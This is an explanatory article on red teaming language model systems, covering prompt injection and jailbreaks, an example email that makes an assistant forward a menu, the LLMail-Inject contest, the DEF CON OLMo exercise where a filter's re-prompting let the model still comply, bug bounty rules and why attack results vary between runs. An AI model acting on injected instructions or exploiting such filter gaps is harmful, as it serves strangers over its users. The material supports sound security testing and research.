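# Automated, reproducible attack generation for testing language model systems

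## Red teaming of language model systems and what reproducible means

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find failures before others do. The term came to artificial intelligence (AI) from warfare by way of cybersecurity. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines AI red teaming as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. A language model system is a product built around a large language model, a program that reads text and produces more text in response. Testers write inputs meant to make the system misbehave, and many now use other programs to write those inputs. A failure may not appear again when the tester repeats the same input. Whoever decides on a fix will ask whether the tester can reproduce the failure, and "reproduce" has at least three meanings.

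### The system and the people who test it

A language model is usually used as part of a language model system, which consists of the model and its system prompt, filters, tools, data sources and settings. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the model, which is the trained component, from the system, which adds data inputs, software and interfaces.

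An email assistant has all these parts. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The software fetches the messages from the mailbox, which is the data source. It places them after the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, and passes the combined text to the model. The model outputs either a summary or a request to use a tool, such as a function that forwards a message, and the software carries out any such request. A filter may scan incoming mail for suspicious text. The settings include the version of the model and the amount of randomness in its answers.

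NIST traces many weaknesses of such systems to a design in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. SQL injection, an older flaw in databases, has a similar cause. The assistant's model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stretch of text, and it may act on a sentence in the email as if the user had typed it.

Suppose a tester sends an email to a test account with a friendly request to forward the canteen menu to a second test address. The user asks the assistant only for a summary, but it also forwards the menu. This harms nobody, but the assistant has acted on a stranger's request. The attack goal is the unwanted behaviour the tester tries to cause, in this case forwarding the menu. The attack is that particular email. The target is the assistant in a stated configuration, with a specific model version, system prompt,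 filter and mailbox. An attack generator is a program or model that writes the emails in the tester's place.

Someone or something must also decide whether the attack succeeded, and that is the judge. For the canteen menu a short rule is enough, since the software's log records whether the forwarding tool ran and with which address. Other attack goals leave more room for argument. A tester who wants to know whether a reply is offensive needs a person, a trained classifier or another language model as judge. The harness is the software that runs attacks against the target, records the results and calls the judge. In garak, an open-source testing tool that Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe, the harness picks the sets of attacks to run and passes the target's outputs to "detectors", which are judges under another name. (Engineers also use "harness" for the software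 that surrounds a model and lets it act as an agent.)

Microsoft and several research institutes ran a contest on almost exactly this example. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMail-Inject* that 839 people registered between December 2024 and April 2025 to trick a simulated email assistant into sending a message to a fixed address. They made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 distinct prompts. The main phase had 40 targets, each combining a method of fetching mail, a defence and a model. An attempt succeeded only if the assistant fetched the email, the defence missed it and the model called the sending tool with the right arguments.

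About 29,000 distinct prompts got the model to call the tool, but only about 3,000 of them also evaded the defences and so met that strict definition of success. Judging the model alone would have counted roughly ten times as many working attacks as judging the whole system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), based on the practice of Microsoft's own red team, likewise warns that attacks on a model alone may not carry over to the product, and that testers who ignore the filters and databases around the model will miss weaknesses there.

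### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The canteen email is a prompt injection, an attack that gets a model to follow instructions from someone not entitled to give them. A jailbreak, by contrast, gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. The jailbreaker is typically the user, who wants dangerous advice and disguises the request. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists rewording and fictional role-play among the usual disguises. Forwarding a menu is harmless in itself, and the assistant should do it whenever its user asks. It was a failure here only because the sender of an email made the request.

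Wallace and colleagues further divide prompt injections into direct and indirect ones. In a direct injection, the user types text meant to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the text is in third-party material, such as a web page, a search result or the tester's email. The categories overlap in practice, and usage varies. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct attack by the user, and also describes attackers who inject a jailbreak to override a system prompt.

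In 2025 researchers showed that indirect injection through a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial office assistant, give away sensitive data. Microsoft recorded the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, patched it, and knew of no customers harmed through it.

### Three senses of reproducible

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the answers of hosted models vary even at the setting that should remove this randomness. The tester who resends the canteen email may therefore get a forwarded menu on the first run and a plain summary on the second. When Microsoft released its testing toolkit PyRIT in 2024, it named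 this variation as a main difference from traditional software, where the same attack path would probably give similar results each time.

Standard definitions of reproducibility do not settle what a tester should claim. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines "reproducibility" as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" as getting consistent results across studies that each collect new data. The Association for Computing Machinery instead says that an independent team reproduces a result by using the original artifacts and replicates it by using its own. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) finds that repeat studies of commercial models fit neither of the association's definitions well, partly because the models change. It is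 simpler for a tester to state which results must match when a test is repeated.

| Sense of "reproducible" | Question | Test with the saved canteen email |
|---|---|---|
| Identical replay | What exactly happened in that run? | Repeat the run under the recorded conditions and compare the outputs token by token |
| Same success rate | How often does this attack work on this target? | Run it many times on the unchanged assistant and compare the share of successes with the first batch, allowing for chance |
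| Success on a changed system | Does the weakness outlast the change? | Run it many times on the assistant after a change of model, prompt or filter |

Identical replay is the most demanding of these. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, calls it bitwise replay and recommends it for tracing bugs, for forensic audits and for cases where later steps depend on the exact output. It requires a record of the model and its revision, the exact bytes of the prompt, the versions of the serving software and drivers, the hardware, and the other requests in the same batch. Verma considers these controls necessary but says they do not guarantee an identical result. An outsider testing a hosted model cannot see most of this information.

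An identical replay is also poor evidence of how serious a failure is. A failure that normally occurs once in a thousand runs will appear on every replay, and look like a certainty, if the tester holds every condition fixed, including the random draws. The replay helps an engineer find the step at which the assistant went wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how many users will encounter the problem.

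To tell whether a finding has been reproduced, the tester needs a success rate. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, argue that work with language models should count as replicated when it recovers the same distribution of results, even if the outputs differ. Suppose the canteen email attack works in 12 of 40 runs on Monday and a colleague gets 10 of 40 on Tuesday. The finding has held up even if no two replies match, because chance could easily produce a gap of that size. A saved attack's replay rate is the share of fresh runs in which it succeeds again. For a whole collection of attacks, testers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals or of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

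An attack's success rate can stay about the same when other researchers reimplement it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns published jailbreak papers into runnable code. Success rates for the 30 attacks rebuilt with it averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Overshoots and undershoots cancel in that average, so it is good evidence against a general bias but weaker evidence about any single attack.

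The target must be unchanged, though, including parts that few testers think to record, such as the serving engine, which is the software that executes the model. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which the jailbreak success rate shifted by 8.9 percentage points when only the engine changed.

A steady overall rate can also hide changes in individual results. In one of Verma's experiments, on school mathematics problems, reusing stored computation changed the text of 34 to 47 percent of answers. Net accuracy hardly changed, but between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of the answers went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right. By analogy, a collection of attacks might keep its ASR while the one attack in a tester's report stops working, which is a reason to measure that attack's own replay rate. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that even a perfectly stable measure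 can be biased. For example, a judge that mistakes a summary of the menu for a forwarded menu will make the same mistake in every batch.

Success on a changed system is closest to what Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call robustness, where similar findings appear under different models, versions or prompts. In the email contest, for example, participants wrote their attacks against two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini. The organisers later replayed attacks on other models, and Abdelnabi and colleagues report an ASR of 58 percent on GPT-4o, 47 percent on GPT-5 mini and 32 percent on Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Fewer than 5 percent of attacks had succeeded against SecAlign on earlier benchmarks. Such carry-over suggests a systematic flaw, one that recurs across many inputs, rather than a quirk of a single model.

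After a fix, the tester hopes that the same attack will no longer succeed. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a class of direct prompt injections that imitate the target's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model that OpenAI had trained against automatically generated attacks. The two models differ in other ways too, so the figures do not isolate the effect of that training. The figures also cover only this known class of attack, and an attacker who studies the new model may find another.

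This kind of comparison requires measuring the attack's success rate beforehand. If the canteen email worked in 30 percent of runs before an update, one failed run afterwards is almost no evidence of a fix, because the email already failed in 70 percent of runs.

### From typed prompts to trained attackers

The first testers of language models wrote their inputs by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked that one. Researchers responded by paying people to write hostile questions and by writing templates, but human labour limited the number and variety of tests.

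Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used one language model to write questions for a target chatbot and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7 percent) drew offensive replies. The team then trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew such replies. The most aggressive version succeeded more than 40 percent of the time, but it did so by repeating itself, with 78 percent of its questions containing the word "invisible". Because the chatbot sampled its replies at random, the 3.7 percent rate for the whole batch does not show how often any one of the 18,444 questions would draw an offensive reply if asked again.

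Companies soon began connecting chatbots to search engines, mailboxes and other tools, which gave attackers more places to hide instructions. Testers still shared much of what they knew on Twitter and Discord, and Derczynski and colleagues complained that such ad hoc methods were hard to replicate and depended entirely on individual skill. Open tools gave testers a common way to run attacks and store the results. Garak appeared in June 2023, and in February 2024 Microsoft released PyRIT, which had started as one-off scripts and been used internally for two years.

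By the end of 2025, AI companies were routinely using automated attackers to test their own products. OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser that December because its automated red teaming had found a new class of prompt injections. In July 2026 it announced GPT-Red, an attacking model that it trained against a changing group of defending models, using as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use and still uses human and outside testers.

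## Why findings that cannot be reproduced rarely get fixed

An outside tester can report a failure in a language model system but usually cannot fix it. That job falls to an engineer who did not see the failure and has other reports waiting. In ordinary software, developers rate the steps for reproducing a failure as the most helpful part of a report, and they seldom fix a failure they cannot reproduce. There is less evidence about language model systems, and it comes mainly from one public exercise in 2024 and from companies' rules for paying outside testers.

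### From report to repair

Suppose a tester sends the developer of the email assistant only a screenshot of the forwarded canteen menu. The engineer who receives it has to see the failure, find its cause, change something and confirm that the change worked.

To reproduce the failure, the engineer writes a similar email, sends it to a test account and asks for a summary. The assistant produces the summary and forwards nothing. Perhaps the tester's email had different wording, or the tester used an older version of the assistant, or had asked it a few messages earlier to forward the menu. The attack may also work in three runs out of ten, and the engineer's run was one of the seven in which it fails. The engineer cannot tell from a screenshot which explanation is right.

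To find the cause, the engineer usually changes one thing at a time. They might switch off the filter, shorten the system prompt or delete a sentence from the email, then check whether the forwarding happens more or less often. If the forwarding never happens, every variation gives the same result. A full log would partly make up for this, because the engineer could see that the filter passed the email and that the model then called the forwarding tool, but not which words in the email led to the call.

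The engineer can make a change without reproducing the finding, for instance by adding a warning about strangers' requests to the system prompt. But the engineer cannot then confirm that the warning worked, because the assistant did not forward the menu in tests either before or after the change.

### Bug reports in ordinary software

*What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Bettenburg, Just and colleagues, 2008) surveyed experienced developers and bug reporters on the open-source projects Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. The survey received 466 responses, 156 of them from developers, and excluded those that contradicted themselves. Developers reported which items in a bug report they had used when fixing bugs, and which three had helped most. Of the developers who had used steps to reproduce, 83 percent put them among the top three. The figure was 57 percent for stack traces, which list the functions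 a program was running when it crashed, and 51 percent for test cases. Errors in the steps to reproduce also topped the list of problems that caused delay, at 79 percent, followed by incomplete information at 74 percent.

When Bettenburg and colleagues asked reporters what developers need, 78 percent named steps to reproduce. But about half of those who had supplied such steps counted them among the hardest items to provide, and three-quarters of those who had supplied test cases said the same of test cases. Giving reporters tools that record what happened would therefore achieve more than telling them to be more careful.

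In *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports*, Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah (2014) collected 188,319 bug reports from five open-source projects and one company. Developers had marked 32,124 of them, or 17 percent, as non-reproducible at least once. These reports stayed active about three months longer on average than other reports and involved about as many people. Only 3 percent were later marked "fixed". The researchers read 120 of those and found that about two-thirds had led to a change in the code. On that basis, roughly 2 percent of non-reproducible reports led to a repair of their own.

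The 2 percent figure makes the outcome look worse than it was. Joorabchi and colleagues sorted 1,643 non-reproducible reports by cause, and in 45 percent of cases developers had apparently already removed the bug while fixing something else. Developers also used the "non-reproducible" label loosely, sometimes for reports they considered unimportant. In the Firefox project, which supplied more than half of the reports, an automated process applied the label to reports that had gone without comment for a long time, so some may have received it because nobody had worked on them. Joorabchi and colleagues also do not compare the 2 percent with the share of reproducible reports that developers fixed, so their data do not establish how much difference reproduction made.

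The company in the sample did better than the open-source projects. Its developers marked only 4 percent of reports as non-reproducible and later fixed 17 percent of those, while the open-source projects fixed between 1 and 9 percent of theirs. Joorabchi and colleagues suggest that commercial developers try harder because they have more at stake. If so, whether a report counts as reproducible depends partly on how long developers are willing to try.

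Developers' willingness to work on a bug may depend on who reported it. *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed* (Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2010) found that bugs in Windows Vista and Windows 7 were more likely to be fixed if the reporter was well regarded, or if the people handling them were on the same team and worked near each other. One developer surveyed by Bettenburg and colleagues said that a vague report from a well-known reporter gets more attention, and that developers spend more time trying to reproduce it. An unknown outsider cannot count on that extra effort, so their report needs to make the bug easy to reproduce.

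### The OLMo exercise at DEF CON

The fullest public account of a developer handling reports about a language model comes from DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. In 2023 the AI Village, which runs events on AI there, held a contest to find single examples of bad behaviour. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains that a developer can dismiss any single example as a fluke, because nobody expects a model to be right every time. In 2024 the organisers therefore asked participants for a representative set of inputs on which the model tended to fail.

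*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people spent two days in August 2024 testing OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that screens out harmful requests and replies. They filed 200 reports. The institute had published a model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs, and participants had to show that the system did not match the card. A panel from the institute and the UL Research Institutes, its partner in the safety programme, assessed whether each report was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behaviour contradicted the model card. It paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

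The organisers' software recorded every prompt and output, which removed much of the usual argument about whether a failure had really happened. It also meant that participants could not try a prompt fifty times and present only the three failures, a common kind of distortion. The panel's spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the logged data.

Each report was like a small scientific paper, and the panel had two days for review. It made quick checks first and read closely only the reports that passed them. Most reports failed the quick checks and went back to their authors. The most common reason for rejection was that a participant had sent one new example of a failure the panel already knew about, without showing a systematic flaw.

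This objection differs from "we could not reproduce it". The panel wanted to know whether the system failed across many inputs of the same kind, which a high replay rate for one prompt does not show. The panel would have turned down even a jailbreak that worked on every run if it was a lone example of a known problem.

Participants used to ordinary security work found this frustrating, since one working exploit is normally enough to prove a vulnerability. During the first day, the panel introduced two levels of payment: $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for demonstrating a systematic failure. So many single-prompt jailbreaks arrived that, by the end of the day, the panel paid for a jailbreak only if it was part of a more general demonstration. McGregor and colleagues explain that participants could mass-produce single-prompt jailbreaks and collect many small payments.

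One security engineer went through all these changes. He began by submitting single jailbreaks, objected when the panel rejected them, earned some $50 payments, and objected again when those ended. After several conversations with the panel, he produced more systematic demonstrations. These won him two $500 payments and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, bringing his total to $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe that he would not have persisted without both the early payments and the later, stricter standard. Their explanation is plausible, but it is based on one person over one weekend, and the exercise had no comparison group.

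The reports also helped the panel discover that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than intended. When WildGuard flagged a request, the software prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal, so OLMo could still comply. Participants could not see this arrangement, but many of their reports described its effects.

The panel's immediate changes were to the documentation. For example, after one participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, the panel ruled out that use in the model card. McGregor and colleagues expected later versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports, but did not describe or test a repair to either model. The exercise is therefore much better evidence of what persuades a developer to accept a report than of what gets a model fixed.

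### What companies ask of outside testers

Several AI companies include reproduction in the rules of their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March that covers attacks in which third-party text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive data. To qualify, the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50 percent of the time, so a version of the canteen email that leaked private messages in 30 percent of runs would be ineligible. The announcement does not specify how many runs are needed, and a small number would leave the true rate very uncertain.

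Under the policy Anthropic published in May 2026, a tester gets no reward if the report lacks the detail needed to reproduce the issue. If two people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays the first, provided it can fully reproduce that report. Anthropic also requires a working demonstration, and it may close theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or AI. A tester who uses an attack generator will therefore earn nothing by submitting a long list of unchecked outputs.

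Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, revised in October 2026, covers only vulnerabilities that testers can reproduce on the latest, fully patched version. This is the third sense of "reproducible", success on a changed system, so a valid finding can become ineligible when Microsoft updates the product. Microsoft asks testers to include the conversation's ID number with the steps to reproduce the flaw. It pays up to $30,000 for a complete report of the most serious flaws and a tenth of that for an incomplete one.

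Testers who report flaws to several companies have to work out what each one requires. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes a common reporting form designed to collect what a developer needs to validate, prioritise and reproduce a flaw.

Reproducing a finding perfectly will not help if the company does not want that kind of report. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude ordinary jailbreaks from these programmes, although Anthropic invites testers to email them with enough detail to replicate the problem. Microsoft generally does not pay for prompt injections that affect only the attacker, or for attacks that reveal the system prompt. Google (2023) excluded problems it already knew about, and harmful answers containing information already available online, from the AI reports it would reward.

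Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They typically affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. Google also has difficulty deciding when two jailbreaks are the same, and so who reported one first, and there may be infinitely many of them. These reasons apply whether or not a jailbreak can be reproduced. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguishes security loopholes, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are often part of a useful feature. Google may respond to an abuse risk by limiting large-scale misuse while leaving the feature in place.

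A tester can sometimes get a jailbreak accepted by showing that it is general. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that reliably works across a wide range of requests. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biology questions and access to a model with the same safeguards as its latest public one, so everyone attacks a known target with the same goals. The DEF CON panel similarly stopped paying for single jailbreaks but kept paying for systematic ones.

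*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, USENIX Security 2026) reports on the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, of which 36 percent had no established policy and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. For many products, then, even a tester with good evidence may not know where to send a report.

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, counted the reasons companies gave for excluding AI issues. Lack of reproducibility came up five times, less often than lack of demonstrable impact (eight) and expected model behaviour (seven), but more often than low risk (four) and the impossibility of a patch (two). Some of the companies most open to AI reports made exceptions to their exclusions for issues that testers could reproduce or demonstrate convincingly.

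### When one unrepeated failure is enough

McGregor and colleagues recorded which reports a panel accepted, and Piao and colleagues recorded which reports companies say they will accept. Neither group tracked whether reproducible reports led to more repairs. Piao and colleagues do mention that researchers told several commercial providers about an attack that used an imperceptible change in the encoding of a text. The researchers received little response, and most of the providers did not fix the flaw at the time. Piao and colleagues do not attribute this to difficulty in reproducing the attack.

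The claim that irreproducible findings about AI systems rarely get fixed rests largely on an analogy with ordinary software. The analogy probably understates the problem in one respect. A programmer who cannot trigger a bug can still sometimes find it by reading the code. Joorabchi and colleagues call a bug non-reproducible only if all attempts to reproduce it have failed and reading the code gives no clue to the cause. If the cause lies in a model's trained weights, which are billions of numbers, the engineer has nothing comparable to read and has to rely more on experiments.

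But a failed reproduction also means less when the target is a language model. Joorabchi and colleagues classified non-reproducible reports for ordinary software and attributed only 3 percent to random behaviour, compared with 24 percent to differences between the tester's and the developer's computers. Random behaviour is normal in a language model, so an accurate report can easily fail on the first retry. An engineer who closes the report after one try is applying a habit from ordinary software that doesn't suit language models.

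A required success rate can also screen out dangerous failures. Suppose an email makes an assistant leak a password once in a thousand runs. An attacker who gets it into 100,000 mailboxes can expect about 100 passwords, but an engineer who tries it five times has a 99.5 percent chance of seeing no leak. If the attack worked in half of all runs, five tries would miss it only about 3 percent of the time. Because rare failures are so hard to confirm, a busy team can reasonably set a threshold like OpenAI's when deciding which reports to pay for. That difficulty would not justify leaving the rarer attack unfixed, and OpenAI's rules don't commit the company to doing so. OpenAI will also consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

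Developers of ordinary software already make allowances of this kind. One told Bettenburg and colleagues that serious defects get prompt attention, while attention to less important ones depends on how clear the report is. Another said that if the steps take more than about an hour to set up, the bug has to be quite serious before anyone looks at it. Hanov goes further in *Asking users for steps to reproduce bugs, and other dumb ideas*, saying that refusing to fix a serious problem until someone supplies reproducible steps is an excuse for laziness.

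Joorabchi and colleagues give an example of the harm such a refusal can do. Someone reported to Facebook that anyone could post on other users' walls. Facebook's engineers replied that they could not act on a report without enough detail to reproduce the issue, and the reporter later exposed the flaw. Since the flaw was real, Facebook would have done better to ask for the missing details than to dismiss the report.

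A complete record of a single run is sometimes enough to justify a repair. Suppose the canteen email worked once and never again, but the harness saved everything. The engineer can see from the log what text the model received, that the model asked to forward the menu, and that the software did so. The forwarding address appears in the stranger's email but not in anything the user typed. The software therefore lets the model send mail to any address without asking the user. Requiring confirmation would be a sensible repair whether the model makes this mistake in half of all runs or in one of a thousand.

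The engineer can test that repair too, by feeding the recorded request directly into the software and checking that a confirmation question appears. The test does not run the model, so randomness in the model's answers cannot affect the result. If the engineer instead rewords the system prompt or retrains the model, the log of one run is not enough to tell whether the change worked. The engineer then needs an attack that succeeds often enough to measure.

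## Finding out why the same attack gives different results

The canteen email may make the assistant forward the menu on one run but not the next, or it may work for the tester but never for the engineer. The cause could be the judge, the text that reached the model, random sampling, the server's arithmetic or an update to the service. Checking them in that order saves effort, because the first two checks can start from saved records, while the others need new runs of the target.

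### The judge

If the judge is a language model, it can give different verdicts on the same reply, just as the target can give different replies to the same prompt. To test for this, the tester has the judge grade a saved reply, say, twenty times. The target does not run, so any disagreement comes from the judge.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, made a similar check within a larger study of refusals. Four small open models answered 876 harmful requests repeatedly, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each reply to be a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For some requests, a model gave five byte-identical replies. The judge still labelled these inconsistently for 1 of 643 such requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 to Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge that is consistent on one target's replies may thus be inconsistent on another's. Larsen left the judge's randomness at its default setting,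 which probably added to the inconsistency.

Automated judges also make mistakes when a model rewords its reply. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, sent models the same prompts under different server conditions and collected the cases in which an automated scorer changed its verdict. A manual review of 63 such cases found only 17 real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as misreading a refusal because it was phrased differently. Only one person did the review, but so many errors are a good reason to read a few pairs of replies before looking for a technical cause.

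The tester can hold the judge fixed by keeping the same model version and instructions, reducing the judge's randomness as far as possible, and grading old and new replies together. The canteen email example doesn't have this problem because its judge is a simple rule.

### The text that reached the model

The same attack email can give different results because the rest of the model's input can change between runs, and sometimes the email isn't in the input at all. The software in an email assistant may add the date, earlier messages in the conversation, stored notes about the user, retrieved documents and the output of tools to what the tester wrote. Suppose the assistant fetches the ten newest messages. At nine o'clock the canteen email is among them, but by noon fifteen others have arrived and it is no longer fetched. Or the assistant may have stored a note last week that the user likes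 to share the menu with a colleague, and the software now adds that note to the input.

Much smaller differences can matter too. OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* tells users to look for an extra space, a line break or a hidden character.

The tester saves the complete inputs from a successful run and a failed run and compares them line by line. If they differ, the tester sends each version directly to the model many times, bypassing the mailbox and the rest of the software. If one version succeeds more often, the tester can swap the differences one at a time until both succeed equally often. Later runs should use a copy of the mailbox, a fixed date, an empty memory and recorded tool outputs.

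If the two inputs match, or the gap disappears when the tester bypasses the software, the next possible cause to check is how the parts of the system are connected. With the WildGuard filter at DEF CON, for example, the software prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. McGregor and colleagues report that this made the system more susceptible to jailbreaks.

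Such a setting also makes results harder to repeat. A fixed refusal is the same on every run, but the model's response to a second request is sampled randomly and can change between runs. If OLMo ignored the added instructions one time in twenty, an attack that the filter caught every time would still succeed in 5 percent of runs. The filter would then seem to the tester to miss attacks at random. A tester with a log of every call to the model could see the second request. An outsider without the log can send a plainly forbidden request many times and compare the refusals, because a fixed refusal repeats word for word and a model's own refusals usually vary.

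### Random sampling

If the judge is steady and the input is the same, random sampling is the most likely cause. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the server turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, *T*:

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of the assistant's output. One begins a plain summary, the other begins a call to the forwarding tool, and the summary token's score is higher by 2. The tool call has a 12 percent chance at a temperature of 1 and about a 2 percent chance at 0.5. At zero, the server always picks the token with the highest score, so it starts the summary and doesn't forward the menu. The server makes its random choices with a number generator that starts from a seed, and the same seed gives the same choices if the probabilities are also the same.

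Larsen's study measured how much sampling affects refusals, using requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Four models answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 70,080 replies. The label changed at least once across the 20 replies for 18 percent of requests to Gemma 3 12B and for 26 to 28 percent of requests to each of the other three models. When only the seed varied, the label changed for an average of 7.8 percent of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1.

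These figures count a request as flipped if even one of its 20 replies differed from the rest, including a change from refusal to partial compliance. When Larsen treated partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests that flipped fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. Instability also varied by topic. Fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label for 89 percent of the requests for copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. All the requests were undisguised and the models were small, so the rates may differ for jailbreaks or larger models.

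A single run is therefore a fair guide to the usual result at temperature zero, but a weaker one at higher temperatures. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply agreed with the majority of five replies in 98.7 percent of cases at temperature zero and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.

To isolate the effect of sampling, the tester sends the saved input perhaps 40 times at the product's normal temperature and 40 times at a temperature of zero. If the outcome varies in the first batch and never in the second, sampling explains the variation. But the test at zero doesn't measure how often the attack will succeed for users. In the two-token example, an attack that works 12 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 would never work at zero. If the tool call had the higher score instead, the attack would always work at zero.

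On a hosted model these controls may be weak or missing. OpenAI describes its seed as a best effort and says outputs will "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and a code identifying the server configuration all match. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, warns that some variation is common even then. Cohere says that repeating a seed gives the same tokens, but that model updates may invalidate the seed. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, points out that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in one of its interfaces and left it out of a newer one.

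Some newer models do not accept a temperature setting. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, lists temperature in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* among the settings that the model no longer supports, and ignores it if a user sends it. OpenRouter says the same of Claude Opus 4.7, where the request succeeds without warning. A tester could therefore believe they had tested at temperature zero when they had not. A tester can check this by asking an open-ended question many times at a low temperature and again at a high one. If the answers are equally varied, the setting probably has no effect.

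### Variation at temperature zero

Outputs can still differ when the model always takes the highest-scoring token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines traced the cause to rounding. Computers round the numbers used to calculate the scores to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip groups its additions, so other users' traffic can slightly change the scores. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one comes first, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different token.

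According to Thinking Machines, a user can get different results from the same prompt because the server processes it together with other requests, and those requests change. The server gives the same results whenever it processes exactly the same set of requests. For this reason, Thinking Machines rejects, for language models, the explanation many engineers had given, that results vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

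In the company's experiment, a large Qwen model answered the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. The next token began his birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in 8. The company then replaced the server's low-level routines, called kernels, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

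*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the GPUs also change answers. The effect is greatest in models that reason at length before answering, because an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

The wording changes far more often than the outcome. In Larsen's test at temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies for only 17.6 percent of requests, but the label changed for just 9.2 percent, and some of those changes came from the judge. After the manual review, Kadadekar estimated the rate of real changes caused by batch conditions at about 0.16 percent in three small models. In a test of 15 models, between 0 and 2.39 percent of automated verdicts changed, and models whose wording varied more also tended to have more changed verdicts. For most attacks, then, batching has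 little effect on the success rate compared with sampling. It matters more when a replay must be identical, or when an attack leaves the model almost equally likely to refuse or comply.

A tester with their own server can check whether batching causes the variation by sending the attack repeatedly at temperature zero, first on its own and then while the server handles other traffic. If the outcome varies only with other traffic, batching is the likely cause, and switching on batch-invariant kernels should remove the variation. Kadadekar tested this fix on 55 prompts whose scores had changed before. On the standard version of vLLM, a widely used serving engine, 22 of the scores changed again, and none changed in its batch-invariant mode.

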